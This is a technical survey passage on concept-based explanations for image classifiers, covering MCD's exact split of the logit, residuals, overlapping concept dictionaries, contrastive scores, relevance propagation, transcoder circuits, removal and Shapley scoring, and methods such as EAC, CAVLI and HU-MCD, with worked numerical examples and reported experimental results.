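All of these scores divide $g(uV^{\mathsf T})$, the output for the rebuilt activation, rather than the network's actual output, $g(a)$. The difference between the two comes from the residual, which a chart of concept scores does not show.

*Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff, 2023) adds that bar. It also defines a concept as a subspace, such as a plane, rather than a single direction, so one concept can include several related directions.

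To find the subspaces, MCD takes the vectors at individual grid positions in the last feature layer and writes each one as a combination of as few of the others as possible. The vectors in each combination tend to come from the same subspace as the vector they reproduce, so the algorithm can use these combinations to sort the vectors into clusters. It then uses PCA to find a small set of basis vectors for each cluster. The directions perpendicular to all the concept subspaces form one more subspace, the *orthogonal complement*, which serves as the residual.

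Any activation now splits in exactly one way into a part $a_l$ for each concept and a part $a_\perp$ for the residual. With a linear last step, the logit splits with it:

$$g_k(a) - b_k = \sum_l w_k \cdot a_l + w_k \cdot a_\perp$$

Vielhaben and colleagues call this a *completeness relation*. Each term is the contribution of one concept in one image, and for a one-dimensional concept it is the coordinate times the weight. They note that the terms also satisfy the Shapley axioms, because the model simply adds the parts. The same split works at every grid position before averaging, which gives each concept a heatmap of where it raised or lowered the logit.

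The relation is exact: the calculation uses the model's own weights and loses nothing. In that sense it guarantees the link between explanation and model that Vielhaben and colleagues claim. However, the sum would be just as exact with random subspaces, as long as the residual made up the rest, so its exactness is weak evidence for the concepts. Vielhaben and colleagues use a deletion test to address the separate question of whether the parts correspond to anything the network uses as a unit.

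In one example, a ResNet-50 labels a photograph "police van", and the paper tentatively interprets the five concepts as windows with livery, livery, blue lights, building and tyres. All five contribute positively, and only the residual, which covers mainly the background, contributes negatively. The five contributions therefore add up to more than the logit without its bias, and a reader who saw only those five would miss that the rest of the picture counted against the class.

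MCD also maps how strongly each concept is present at each position. Across the test images for ten classes, the average correlation between this presence map and the positive part of the contribution map was 0.45. This suggests that the two are related, but the correlation is too low for presence to be a good substitute for contribution.

### How to read a large residual

The number of concepts in MCD depends on a target for the *completeness score*:

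$$\eta = 1 - \frac{\lVert w_\perp\rVert^2}{\lVert w_k\rVert^2}$$

Here $w_\perp$ is the part of the class's weight vector that lies outside all the concepts. Vielhaben and colleagues add concepts until $\eta$ reaches 0.5, at which point $w_\perp$ is still 71% as long as the whole weight vector. Because $\eta$ depends only on the weights, it is the same for every image, and a value of 0.5 does not mean that the concepts explain half of any logit. How much the residual contributes to an image's logit depends on how much of that image's activation lies outside the concepts.

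Suppose a logit is 10 above its bias, with 3 from stripes, 2 from a mane and 5 from the residual. A chart of only the named concepts would give stripes 60% of the credit, although they contributed 30% of the 10. The chart would still rank stripes and mane correctly, but it wouldn't show that stripes were the main reason, because the unnamed residual contributed more.

A small residual contribution is more reassuring, but it can also mislead. It is a single total for everything the concepts leave out, so a missed feature contributing +4 could cancel another contributing −4. Comparing the length of $a_\perp$ with that of $a$ helps identify cases where this may be happening. If most of the activation is in the residual but its contribution is near zero, either the classifier does not use most of what the layer encodes or large effects cancel.

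When the residual is large, an analyst can look for the unexplained evidence by adding concepts or by extracting them from a wider set of images. The residual's heatmap may also show where that evidence is in the image. Spreading the residual over the named concepts so that the chart adds up to 100% would mislead readers, because it hides how much of the prediction those concepts leave unexplained.

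### Overlapping concepts share credit

A complete division can still change when the analyst changes the list of concepts. Suppose a photograph's last-layer activation is (4, 2), and the zebra logit is the first number plus half the second, which makes 5. The table shows how this logit is divided under two dictionaries that both contain the stripe vector (1, 0) and rebuild the activation perfectly.

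| Dictionary | Coordinates | Contribution of stripes | Contribution of the other concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes (1, 0) and grass (0, 1) | 4 and 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Stripes (1, 0) and hide (1, 1) | 2 and 2 | 2 | 3 |

The photograph, the network, the stripe vector and its class weight are unchanged, yet the contribution of stripes has halved. The hide vector points partly in the direction of stripes, so it now accounts for part of the activation that stripes accounted for before. Occlusion, integrated gradients and Shapley values can't detect this, because all three are computed from the coordinates.

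If the dictionary contains all three vectors, the coordinates aren't unique. The hide coordinate can be anything from 0 to 2, and as it rises, the contribution of stripes falls from 4 to 2. Preferring few active concepts doesn't determine which division to use, because both divisions in the table use two concepts. This ambiguity is a particular risk with the large dictionaries of sparse autoencoders.

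If the concepts were perpendicular, adding one would not change the coordinates of the others. But networks have no obvious reason to store related concepts at right angles. When Vielhaben and colleagues tried versions of their method with perpendicular concepts, almost everything that mattered ended up in a single concept.

Another option is to erase the whole stripe direction from the activation, whatever else is in the dictionary. *Contrastive Concept Importance* does this in some of its tests, by subtracting the activation's projection onto the concept vector:

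$$a' = a - (a \cdot \hat v)\,\hat v$$

where $\hat v$ is the concept vector scaled to length one. For stripes this removes 4 from the logit with either dictionary. For hide it removes 4.5. The two effects add up to 8.5, which is more than the whole logit, because each erasure also takes out what the two concepts share. So an analyst can have scores that add up or scores that don't depend on the neighbouring concepts, but with overlapping vectors generally not both. If two concepts overlap strongly, their combined contribution is usually a safer thing to report than the split between them.

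### Which output to divide

So far the output has been the logit of one class, which leaves out the scores of competing classes. Suppose floppy ears add 5 to the "beagle" logit and 4.5 to the "English foxhound" logit, while a particular coat pattern adds 2 to "beagle" and 0.5 to "English foxhound". The ears contribute more to the beagle logit, but the coat contributes more to the choice between the two breeds, because it widens the gap between their logits by 1.5 and the ears widen it by only 0.5.

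A probability takes the other classes into account, but it makes the scores depend more on the attribution method. If one class leads another by 6 logits, with 4 from one concept and 2 from a second, removing the first concept lowers the probability from 0.998 to 0.881, while removing the second lowers it only to 0.982. Occlusion therefore makes the first concept look about seven and a half times as important as the second. Integrated gradients keeps the ratio at two to one, because the probability's slopes for the two concepts shrink by the same factor along the path. With more than two classes, the probability also depends on every other logit, which makes a concept's score harder to interpret.

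*Contrastive Concept Importance* instead applies integrated gradients in concept coordinates to the margin between a target class and its rival, or *foil*,

$$M(u) = g_{\text{target}}(uV^{\mathsf T}) - g_{\text{foil}}(uV^{\mathsf T})$$

from a baseline of zero. A positive score means that the concept favoured the target, and a negative one means that it favoured the foil. At the last layer, where the paper works, the score is

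$$u_i\,(w_{\text{target}} - w_{\text{foil}})\cdot v_i$$

which splits into the concept's effect on the target logit and its effect on the foil logit. The split is worth keeping. A score near zero could come from a concept that neither class uses, or from one that raises both logits strongly and equally, like the ears.

The researchers extracted ten concepts from images of beagles and averaged the scores over images that a ResNet-50 labelled "beagle". One concept had a strongly negative score against "English foxhound", although a standard ranking would have presented it as evidence for "beagle". Another was important for "beagle" in general but mattered much less to the choice between the two breeds. Several of the leading concepts raised the logits of both breeds, so their effects partly cancelled out. More of the concepts clearly favoured "beagle" when the comparison was with the Rhodesian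 ridgeback, which the network confuses with the beagle less often.

The paper tested its rankings on 202 pairs of classes by erasing the top two concepts from the activation and measuring how far the margin moved in the predicted direction. The contrastive ranking beat both a random ranking and the ordinary class ranking, the latter especially for concepts that favour the foil. The comparison with the class ranking gives the contrastive ranking an advantage, because an ordinary class ranking has no signs and isn't about that pair of classes. Still, it shows that the class ranking misses information that a user would want when asking why the model chose one class over another.

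The researchers also tested whether erasing the top two concepts changed only the choice between the two classes or also the score for a broader group, such as dogs against everything else. For close pairs, it changed both. The concepts that separated beagles from foxhounds in this network also provided much of its evidence for "dog", so they shouldn't be read as only breed differences.

The paper warns against relying on the size of its scores, because NMF only approximates the activation. But the order and direction of the effects held up when concepts were erased from the original activation. The beagle dictionary may also lack features typical of foxhounds, in which case evidence for the foil would go into the residual.

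For a wrong prediction, the natural classes to compare are the predicted class and the correct one. For a correct but uncertain prediction, they are the two highest-scoring classes. Comparing two classes doesn't explain why the network didn't predict a third.

### Finding a concept in the photograph

A concept's contribution to the logit doesn't show which part of the image produced it. When concepts come from a grid, as in ICE and MCD, each position already has its own coordinate. CRAFT averages over positions first, so it has to trace a coordinate back to the pixels.

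This takes some care, because CRAFT gets its coordinates by solving an optimisation problem, and it isn't obvious how to take the derivative of a solver. In *CRAFT*, Fel and colleagues use *implicit differentiation*, which works from the conditions that the solution satisfies and ignores the steps that led to it. For fixed concept vectors the idea is fairly simple. Coordinates that are zero normally stay at zero when the activation changes slightly. The positive ones, $u_P$, are the ordinary least-squares solution for their own concept vectors $V_P$:

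$$u_P = a\,V_P\,(V_P^{\mathsf T}V_P)^{-1}$$

This is linear in $a$, so its derivative is easy to compute, and the usual backward pass through the network carries the gradient from $a$ to the pixels. Any gradient-based saliency method can then produce a *concept attribution map* for one concept. Gradient-free methods, such as covering parts of the image, also work, because the analyst can solve for the coordinates again after each change.

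These maps explain the concept coordinate. For the astronaut that a ResNet-50 labels "shovel", one map marks the pixels that the network encoded as ski pants. The map doesn't depend on the shovel logit, so it would look the same even if ski pants had no weight for "shovel". It shows where the concept is, but the user also needs the concept's contribution to see how much it affected the prediction.

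### Passing relevance back through one channel

Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) introduced Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*. CRP starts from the class logit instead, so its maps do depend on the prediction. It treats each channel of a layer as a concept, so it needs no dictionary.

It builds on an older method, layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output backwards through the network and divides it at every unit. Let $z_{ij}$ be what unit $i$ adds to the input of unit $j$ in the next layer, and let $z_j$ be the sum of these amounts. If unit $j$ has received relevance $R_j$, it passes on

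$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j$$

to unit $i$. If two units added 3 and 1, and the unit above them holds a relevance of 8, they get 6 and 2. The total stays the same from layer to layer, down to the pixels. The rule is less comfortable when the amounts nearly cancel. Inputs of 3 and −2 would get 24 and −16, which still add up to 8 but look much more dramatic.

CRP adds a condition by setting the relevance of every channel except one to zero at a chosen layer, then propagating the remaining relevance towards the input. This produces a heatmap for that channel and class, and its sum is the channel's contribution. For a northern flicker, a type of woodpecker, the most relevant channel responded to dots, and others responded to red spots and black eyes. An ordinary heatmap had highlighted mainly the head, without showing whether the colour or the shape of the markings mattered.

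One of the paper's examples shows that starting from the logit helps distinguish channels that a measure of presence would treat as roughly the same concept. Four channels of a VGG-16 network all respond to buttons and keys, and their activations look similar on photographs of laptops and remote controls. Achtibat and colleagues found that for "remote control", the two channels for round buttons had positive relevance and the one for keyboard layouts had negative relevance. For "laptop", the signs were almost reversed. The fourth channel had little relevance for either class but mattered for "typewriter keyboard".

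In another example from the same paper, the network labelled a photograph "safe", and part of the relevance fell on a watermark. The researchers switched off the 20 most relevant filters in that region, one after another, and concluded that the watermark had contributed to the prediction but was not necessary for it.

Using channels as concepts spares the analyst from repeating an extraction with another seed or choosing a set of images. But a channel need not correspond to one thing. A filter that responded to the watermark also responded to a puma's whiskers and to spider webs. The watermark also activated at least six filters, so its relevance was spread over several entries in the list, each of which could look minor. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that sets of filters often encode a concept together. This is the same problem of overlapping concepts, except that the analyst can't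 choose a better dictionary.

### Concept circuits in vision transformers

CRP can also trace relevance from one channel to the channels below it. In one photograph of a bee-eater, it traced the relevance of a channel for "animal on branch" to lower channels for horizontal wood and colourful feathers. By 2026 researchers were drawing graphs of similar connections, called *circuits*, for vision transformers. These networks cut an image into patches, then alternate between attention, which moves information between patches, and a small network called an MLP, which transforms each patch separately.

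A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one layer, but doesn't show how the network gets from the concepts of one layer to those of the next. A *transcoder* has the same sparse design, but is trained to reproduce an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so it imitates a step of the computation. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (Chen, Li and Peng, 2026) uses *cross-layer* transcoders, in which the concepts found at one layer help to reproduce the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

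To explain one image, they run it through the network and compute a weight for each pair of concepts, where $z_s$ and $z_t$ are the strengths of the earlier and the later concept:

$$A_{s\to t} = z_s\,\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial z_s}$$

This is gradient times input, with a later concept in place of the logit. They add up the weights over all patches and keep only the concepts and connections with the most influence on the prediction. For a photograph of a school bus, the graph runs from "blue" and "grid" through wheels and windows to "working vehicle" and "school bus". Since the weights are local slopes, they presumably have the same weakness as in the zebra table. If either of two concepts alone is enough to saturate a later one, both connections can get a weight of zero.

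Chen and colleagues tested how much of the model's behaviour a circuit preserves. They replaced every concept outside the circuit $C$ with its average value and computed

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is a measure such as the class logit, $G$ is the full graph and $\varnothing$ is the empty one. A value of 1 means that the circuit alone is enough. They also computed the same ratio for everything except the circuit, which should be low if the circuit is necessary. (They call this second measure "completeness", a third use of the word.) On CLIP, circuits from cross-layer transcoders did better than circuits from sparse autoencoders by an average of 24.4% on the first measure and 22.1% on the second. The transcoders also won on the other two networks they tried.

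The comparison was fair because both methods used the same dictionary size and sparsity. The result supports transcoders over sparse autoencoders in general. But it doesn't show how often the circuit for a single image is right, because the researchers combined the circuits over all the images of each class before testing them.

Their other experiment also used groups of images. A classifier built on CLIP recognised only 48% of waterbirds photographed on land. They compared the circuits for images with water and land backgrounds, and treated concepts that appeared in only one of the two circuits as background. Replacing these concepts with their averages raised accuracy to 71%, compared with 53% for the same procedure with a sparse autoencoder. Removing an equal number of randomly chosen active concepts lowered accuracy to 22%. Accuracy for landbirds on land fell from 98% to 95%. This is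 good evidence that the circuits identified concepts that influenced the classifier, because the change came from intervening on those concepts.

Other work from 2026 prefers transcoders for similar reasons. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) argues that sparse autoencoders don't cleanly show causal relations between concepts. It replaces each MLP with a transcoder and tracks the residual, since a transcoder only approximates the original. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) also trains one transcoder per layer and keeps 1,024 concepts active at a time. Chen and colleagues chose a sparsity of 35 after finding that allowing more active concepts improved the reconstruction but made each concept less specific. A more exact circuit may well be harder to read.

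Chen and colleagues note that their transcoders mainly cover the MLPs and reflect attention only indirectly, and that a person still has to work out what each concept means. Attention is how one part of a photograph influences the processing of another, so the transcoders might poorly describe a prediction that depends on the relation between two objects.

### Grouping images by the reasons for their label

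Once every image has a score for each concept, an analyst can compare explanations across images. In *A Holistic Approach*, Fel and colleagues treat each image's scores as a point and plot all the points in two dimensions with UMAP, an algorithm designed to keep close neighbours together. They colour each point by its highest-scoring concept. The clusters show the different *strategies* by which the network reaches the same label.

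Two photographs' points lie close together when the concepts contributed in similar amounts, even if the photographs look different. At the last layer, each concept's score is its coordinate multiplied by its class weight, so a concept with zero weight has a score of zero. Two photographs of lemons on different backgrounds would have the same point if the classifier ignored the backgrounds. Clustering the activations directly would tend to separate them.

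For "espresso", the largest group in a ResNet-50 depended on the coffee in the cup, and smaller groups depended on foam, latte art, the handle, or a transparent cup. For "zucchini", the groups included sliced zucchini, stacked zucchini, the flower, the spotted skin, and plants in a vegetable garden. The vegetable garden group deserves a closer look because the network might also label other plants in a vegetable garden "zucchini".

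To find false positives, the analyst groups the images that the network assigns to the class by their scores, and only then uses the correct labels to measure how often the network is right in each group. For "lemon", this exposes the unreliable group of round yellow objects. An engineer can then see which images to collect or inspect next, which the class's overall accuracy would not show. A single mistake is also easier to interpret when it lies among correct images with the same leading concept, as the orange did among lemons with a similar peel.

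The colours simplify a good deal. An image with contributions of 3.1 from peel and 3.0 from shape gets the same colour as one with 6 from peel and nothing else. The groups also depend on the dictionary. If it contains two overlapping versions of "peel", they could look like two strategies.

The choice of output matters again when explaining mistakes. The clusters use scores for a single class, but peel texture probably raises the logit for "orange" as well as for "lemon". It could therefore contribute the most to the lemon logit without deciding between the two classes. Dividing the margin between the "lemon" and "orange" logits for that photograph among the concepts would be a better way to find out.

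## Scoring a concept by removing its regions from the image

One way to score a concept is to cover every part of the photograph that shows it and measure how far the class logit falls. ACE suits this method because its concepts are already groups of image regions. The method is more direct than dividing the logit among concept coordinates, which requires access to the network's activations and gives a result that depends on which concepts the analyst uses to rebuild those activations.

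### A version of ACE for one photograph

An analyst who has run ACE on a class can score its concepts in a new photograph $x$ as follows.

1. Segment the photograph with the same algorithm and settings that ACE used to find the concepts.
2. Run each segment through the network and assign it to the concept whose examples have the most similar activations.
3. Cover all the segments of one concept, $C$, and leave everything else visible.
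4. Run the covered photograph, $x \setminus C$, through the network and record the fall in the logit of class $k$:

$$\Delta_k(C) = f_k(x) - f_k(x \setminus C)$$

5. Uncover the photograph and repeat steps 3 and 4 for the next concept.

The result is a contribution measured relative to the covered photograph. If the predicted class changes in step 4, the concept was also necessary, at least under this way of removing it. With ACE's settings, a photograph has about 145 segments and at most 25 concepts, so the calculation takes fewer than 200 runs of the network.

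Li and colleagues build on similar steps. In one photograph of a jeep, their method gave the front window the highest score, 0.49. In another, where the window wasn't visible, the body of the jeep scored highest.

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert and Lundberg, 2020) classifies removal-based methods by how they remove features, which behaviour of the model they explain, and how they summarise each feature's influence. The procedure above explains a logit and summarises influence by a single removal. It does not specify which segments to remove or what to replace them with.

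### Which segments belong to a concept

ACE segments each image at three resolutions, so every pixel is in three segments, which may belong to different concepts. A van's wheel may be a small segment assigned to "wheel" and also part of a large segment assigned to "side of a van". Suppose covering the wheel lowers the logit by 2 and covering the rest of the side lowers it by another 1. Then "wheel" scores 2 and "side of a van" scores 3, which add up to 5, although covering both lowers the logit by only 3.

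Li and colleagues score the segments at each resolution separately and average the three heatmaps. Averaging works for a heatmap, but they score a concept in one image by summing the scores of its segments, so a concept that appears at all three resolutions can be counted up to three times. It is simpler to use one resolution for the final scores, or to assign each pixel only to the segment that best matches its cluster.

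Step 2 also assigns a concept to every segment, however poor the match. A patch of grass that ACE would have discarded during discovery might end up in "asphalt", and its effect would then count toward that concept. A distance limit prevents this, such as the distance of the farthest example that ACE kept in the cluster. Segments beyond the limit form an "unassigned" group, and the analyst should cover this group and report its effect too, because it plays the same role as the residual. Grobrügge and colleagues exclude such segments when they test HU-MCD, assuming that they carry little conceptual meaning. This assumption is risky for a single photograph, where the unusual region may be the reason for the prediction.

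A segment shown alone also lacks its context. *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (2024) deliberately sets everything outside a segment to zero so that the surroundings can't affect the clustering. But the score is supposed to be about the whole van, and the network may not detect the same thing in an isolated tyre as in a tyre on a van.

Newer segmentation models can also find a concept's regions. *SAM 3* (2025) finds every object in an image that matches a short phrase or an example picture, which would make it easy to cover all the wheels. However, the segmentation model would determine which regions count as wheels, whereas ACE groups regions by how similar their activations are in the classifier.

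### What to put in the hole

A convolutional network needs a value for every pixel, so removing a region means replacing its pixels with other values. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, covered random parts of ImageNet photographs with black squares and found that a ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Once the squares covered a quarter of an image, the predictions were largely unrelated to its content. A fall in the logit after a concept's regions are removed therefore combines the loss of the concept with the effect of the replacement pixels.

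The colour and outline of the fill can bias the score in either direction. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that with black fill, a ResNet-50 often misclassified the prairie grouse as a black grouse. The bias goes the other way with sunglasses, because a black patch in their shape still looks like sunglasses and the logit falls too little. A more accurate segmentation makes this worse.

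Blurring keeps the image closer to a natural photograph but leaves some information in place, so the score may not fall if the network can still recognise blurred stripes. Inpainting fills the hole with plausible content, using an algorithm or a generative model. Balasubramanian and Feizi note that a generative model used to replace a dog's snout may draw another snout. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* favours blurring and inpainting but acknowledges that researchers haven't agreed on a best method. Some recent work still uses black. *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (2026) locates a concept by blacking out one patch at a time and choosing the patch whose removal lowers the concept's score most.

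With vision transformers, Jain and colleagues could drop the covered patches instead of filling them. Balasubramanian and Feizi developed *layer masking* to get a similar effect in convolutional networks. It passes a mask $m$ through the network along with the image, with 1 for visible positions and 0 for hidden ones. If a layer $\ell$ would normally turn its input $z$ into $\ell(z)$, the masked version computes

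$$(z, m) \mapsto \big(\ell(\mathrm{Pad}(z, m)),\ \mathrm{MaxPool}(m)\big)$$

The padding extends the visible values a short way into the hole by repeatedly averaging neighbours, which avoids a sharp edge that the network might detect. The second part updates the mask, counting a position as visible if any of its inputs were visible. The next layer ignores all other positions, and the average at the end of the network covers only the visible ones.

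One test compares layer masking with black and grey fill by hiding more and more of each image in random order and measuring the area under the accuracy curve. For SLIC segments, the area was 0.35 with black fill, 0.42 with grey and 0.54 with layer masking. For small squares, it was 0.18, 0.24 and 0.58. A method that leaked information about the hidden regions would also do well on this test, so a second test hides each object with a mask of its own shape, then cuts the mask into four pieces and swaps them around. Layer masking gave the lowest average accuracy with the intact mask and the highest with the rearranged one, which suggests that it leaks the least about the object's outline.

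An analyst who uses an ordinary fill should at least repeat the calculation with several fills, and cover a random region of the same size and shape for comparison. Jain and colleagues showed how much the fill can matter with LIME, a popular method that covers random sets of regions, records the outputs and fits a linear model whose weights give each region's importance. They ran LIME with eight fill colours, and for the ResNet-50 the most important regions under different colours agreed hardly better than random explanations did.

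### Concepts that back each other up

Removing one concept at a time fails when the network can use another instead, as with the zebra's stripes and mane. Suppose a network recognises a police van from either its wheels or its lettering. The invented logits below are for one photograph, with the rest of the image always visible.

| Visible | Police van logit |
|---|---|
| Wheels and lettering | 8.0 |
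| Wheels only | 7.5 |
| Lettering only | 7.8 |
| Neither | 2.0 |

Covering only the wheels lowers the logit by 0.2 and covering only the lettering lowers it by 0.5, so each looks almost irrelevant, but covering both lowers it by 6.

The Shapley value also counts what each concept adds when the other is missing. The wheels add 5.5 if they are added first (from 2 to 7.5) and 0.2 if they are added second, so their Shapley value is the average, 2.85. The lettering adds 5.8 or 0.5, which averages to 3.15. The two values sum to 6, the total effect. Neither concept is necessary on its own, so it helps to report the single-removal scores beside the Shapley values. If a concept has a small single-removal score but a large Shapley value, another concept can probably support the prediction without it.

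When Kumar and colleagues masked only an animal's ears, the class probabilities barely changed. They attribute this to the network relying on other concepts, which seems to be what happened, but probabilities can stay almost the same even when the logits change a lot.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko already used this kind of calculation for single predictions in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (2010), with random sampling to reduce the computation. In *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions* (2014), they gave the same reason for altering all subsets of the features, which is to account for interactions and redundancies.

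With dozens of image regions, the exact calculation usually requires too much computation. Li and colleagues reduce the computation by considering only a segment's neighbours, which are the segments next to it and those of the same concept. They sample five neighbours, so each segment needs only around 32 subsets. The rest of the image stays visible, so a segment still scores close to zero if a distant segment of a different concept can support the prediction in its place.

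Their experiments on 20 ImageNet classes measure the effect of this refinement. The table gives the accuracy of an Inception-V3 network after removing or adding each method's top concepts.

| Ranking method | Top concept removed | Top five removed | Only top five added |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE (TCAV scores) | 61.0% | 17.9% | 48.6% |
| Single removal | 34.6% | 8.4% | 61.4% |
| Shapley, random sampling | 34.5% | 5.9% | 63.4% |
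| Shapley, neighbours only | 34.2% | 4.7% | 67.8% |

Most of the improvement over ACE comes from scoring concepts by removing them, which is unsurprising because the test also removes them. Shapley values make almost no difference to the choice of the top concept but help rank the rest, as one would expect if the model can rely on some concepts when others are removed. The experiment ranked concepts for whole classes, so it doesn't show how accurate the scores were for individual photographs.

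Shapley values also make the fill problem worse. A single removal leaves most of the photograph intact, but the Shapley calculation includes many images with most of their regions covered, and the network's output is least reliable on those images.

### Explain Any Concept

*Explain Any Concept* (EAC; Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2023) drops the clustering step. It runs Segment Anything on the photograph, treats each segment as a concept, and estimates the segments' Shapley values by sampling.

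To make this affordable, EAC trains a surrogate for each photograph. The surrogate's input $b$ is a list of ones and zeros that states which segments are visible. A small network $q$ turns this list into an activation, and the classifier's own last layer turns the activation into class scores:

$$f'(b) = f_{\text{last}}(q(b))$$

The researchers cover random sets of segments, run the resulting images through the classifier, and train the surrogate $q$ to reproduce the outputs while the last layer stays fixed. They then compute the Shapley values from the surrogate, which is much faster than the classifier. The surrogate only has to match the classifier's outputs on covered versions of one photograph, which is easier than matching them on all images.

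With the surrogate, EAC took about four minutes per ImageNet photograph. The same sampling with the original ResNet-50 took more than 24 hours, probably as much because of the number of samples as because of the lack of a surrogate. At 100 images per second, even exact Shapley values for 20 segments, which need about a million runs, would take about three hours.

To evaluate the explanations, Sun and colleagues inserted segments into a blank image in order of importance, or deleted them from the full image, and measured the area under the class-probability curve.

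| Surrogate | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Seconds per image (insertion runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAC | 81.8 | 12.5 | 245 |
| EAC without the shared last layer | 50.4 | 32.9 | 288 |
| Linear model | 78.1 | 14.1 | 36 |

Sharing the last layer clearly helps. The linear surrogate came close on ImageNet in about a seventh of the time, but on COCO, a second set of photographs, its insertion score was 74.9 against EAC's 87.1. Strangely, the original model, with slightly fewer samples, did much worse than the surrogates, even though Shapley values from the classifier itself ought to be the standard for a surrogate to match. The paper gives no figures for this comparison, so it is hard to tell whether sampling noise caused the gap.

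In the main comparison on ImageNet, EAC scored 83.4 on insertion, ahead of LIME at 76.6. (The paper's text describes DeepLIFT as second best, but its score was 75.2.) On deletion, where lower is better, EAC narrowly led DeepLIFT, 23.8 to 25.3. The rival methods used SLIC segments or groups of pixels, so part of EAC's advantage may come from better segments rather than better scoring of them.

EAC can score something that appears in only one photograph, such as the grass that ACE discards. But its concepts are defined only within that photograph. The explanation can mark a round region under the van as important, but it can't show that the network treats this region like the wheels in other photographs. Saliency maps have the same weakness. An analyst also can't look up how often the same concept led to mistakes.

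The lack of links also affects the ranking within one photograph. Suppose two wheels have Shapley values of 1.5 each and the lettering has 2. EAC lists the lettering first, although the wheels together contribute 3. Linking the two wheels would correct this, and the analyst could then recalculate the Shapley values with "wheels" as one player.

An analyst building a new classifier can avoid removing regions afterwards. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) divides an image with Segment Anything, scores concepts in each segment and combines the results into a logit, so the analyst can read each segment's contribution directly from the logit. This approach does not explain an existing classifier.

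### Does overlap show that the network used a concept?

In *CAVLI*, Shukla, Bharati and Turk (2023) use concept vectors to keep the links between images. They reason that if a prediction depends on a concept, the regions that matter for the prediction should overlap with those the network associates with the concept. But overlap doesn't show that the prediction depends on the concept. A zebra's stripes cover its body, so the two regions would also match for a network that recognises zebras by body shape alone.

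CAVLI runs LIME twice on the same covered versions of a photograph. The first run fits the class output and gives each region a weight for the prediction. The second fits the sensitivity to the concept vector, $\nabla g_k(a) \cdot v$, and gives each region a weight for the concept. With $\gamma$ for the correlation between the two sets of weights, the *Concept Dependency Score* is

$$\mathrm{CDS} = \gamma \cdot \big(\nabla g_k(a) \cdot v\big)$$

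where $a$ is the activation of the uncovered photograph. The paper describes the second run as finding regions associated with the concept, but its formula uses a gradient, which measures sensitivity and not presence.

CAVLI avoids the zebra problem by using the gradient. If the network ignores stripes, the sensitivity is zero and so is the score. But the score is also zero when the effect of the stripes has levelled off. And because CAVLI multiplies the sensitivity by the correlation, and both can be negative, a concept that counts against the class can get a positive score. For example, a sensitivity of −2 and a correlation of −0.8 give a score of +1.6.

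A further problem arises at the last layer. Take a network with two classes, and let $w$ be the difference between their weight vectors. The sensitivity of the probability $p$ is

$$p(1-p)\,(w \cdot v)$$

Covering regions changes $p$, but the concept affects the sensitivity only through the constant $w \cdot v$. Every concept therefore gets the same map, apart from its scale and sign, and the map shows where the network's confidence comes from. If the output is a logit, the sensitivity doesn't change, so the correlation is undefined. With many classes, the maps can differ between concepts, but they still don't show where each concept is. This matters in practice because Shukla and colleagues used the penultimate layer of all their networks.

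The experiments don't settle whether the score reflects the network's use of a concept, because none of them removes a concept. The researchers averaged the scores over 100 images per class and compared them with TCAV. For zebras, stripes averaged 0.17 in GoogleNet, 0.23 in ResNet-50 and 0.45 in InceptionNet, while grassland averaged 0.26, 0.26 and 0.21. Grassland came first in GoogleNet and ResNet-50, although the text says that stripes did. TCAV put stripes first in all three networks.

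They also trained a smile detector on data in which women smiled more often than men. The average score for gender was highest for smiling women, as expected, but it was only 0.013, compared with 0.004 to 0.007 for the other groups.

Covering the overlapping regions would be a better test than measuring the overlap, but it wouldn't separate stripes from body shape either, because covering a striped flank removes both. Every score based on removing regions has this limit. Separating two properties in the same place requires an edit that changes one and keeps the other, such as repainting the zebra without stripes. Kuroki and Yamasaki at least report a concept's region and its contribution separately, so users are less likely to confuse the two.

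### HU-MCD

HU-MCD, by Grobrügge and colleagues, combines Segment Anything regions, links between images, and MCD's exact division of the logit. It extracts segments from 400 training images per class, ignores segments that cover less than 1% of the image, and clusters the activations of the rest into concept subspaces. The number of clusters is the average number of segments per image.

HU-MCD adapts layer masking to obtain a segment's activation without a fill colour. The original padding would erase useful shape information, because a tightly cut tyre could blur into a uniform patch. HU-MCD therefore passes the whole image through the first layer and starts masking only after it. In a ResNet-50, this lets in a narrow band of context around each segment. If a segment covers more than a quarter of the image, HU-MCD shrinks it slightly so that a background segment doesn't reveal the outline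 of the object in front of it.

HU-MCD assigns each segment to the concept most strongly present in its activation. The segment's relevance to the prediction is the part of the logit that comes from that concept's subspace, and a concept's score for the image is the average relevance of its segments. HU-MCD scores the same concepts for the class by dividing the class's weight vector among their subspaces.

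HU-MCD's image scores measure the evidence that a region provides when the network receives little other input, while a removal score measures how much the class score drops without that region. Two concepts that provide redundant evidence could both score high in HU-MCD and close to zero when each is removed alone. The exact sum holds for each activation separately, and the segments pass through the network one at a time, so their scores need not add up to the logit of the whole photograph.

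Grobrügge and colleagues compared HU-MCD with ACE and MCD using a ResNet-50 and ten ImageNet classes. In the first experiment, 41 people each answered 15 questions, five for each method. For each question, they saw a photograph with one concept highlighted and matched it to one of five sets of examples from the same class.

| Method | Correct matches | Concepts that people found recognisable | Recognisable and with a unique description |
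|---|---|---|---|
| HU-MCD | 70.2% | 67.1% | 61.0% |
| ACE | 42.9% | 45.7% | 37.8% |
| MCD | 31.2% | 50.3% | 38.4% |

HU-MCD's lead was statistically significant in the first two columns. MCD's drop in the last column fits the researchers' observation that its concepts for a class often looked alike. The study excluded people who scored below 20%, which the researchers give as chance level, and measured only whether people could recognise the concepts.

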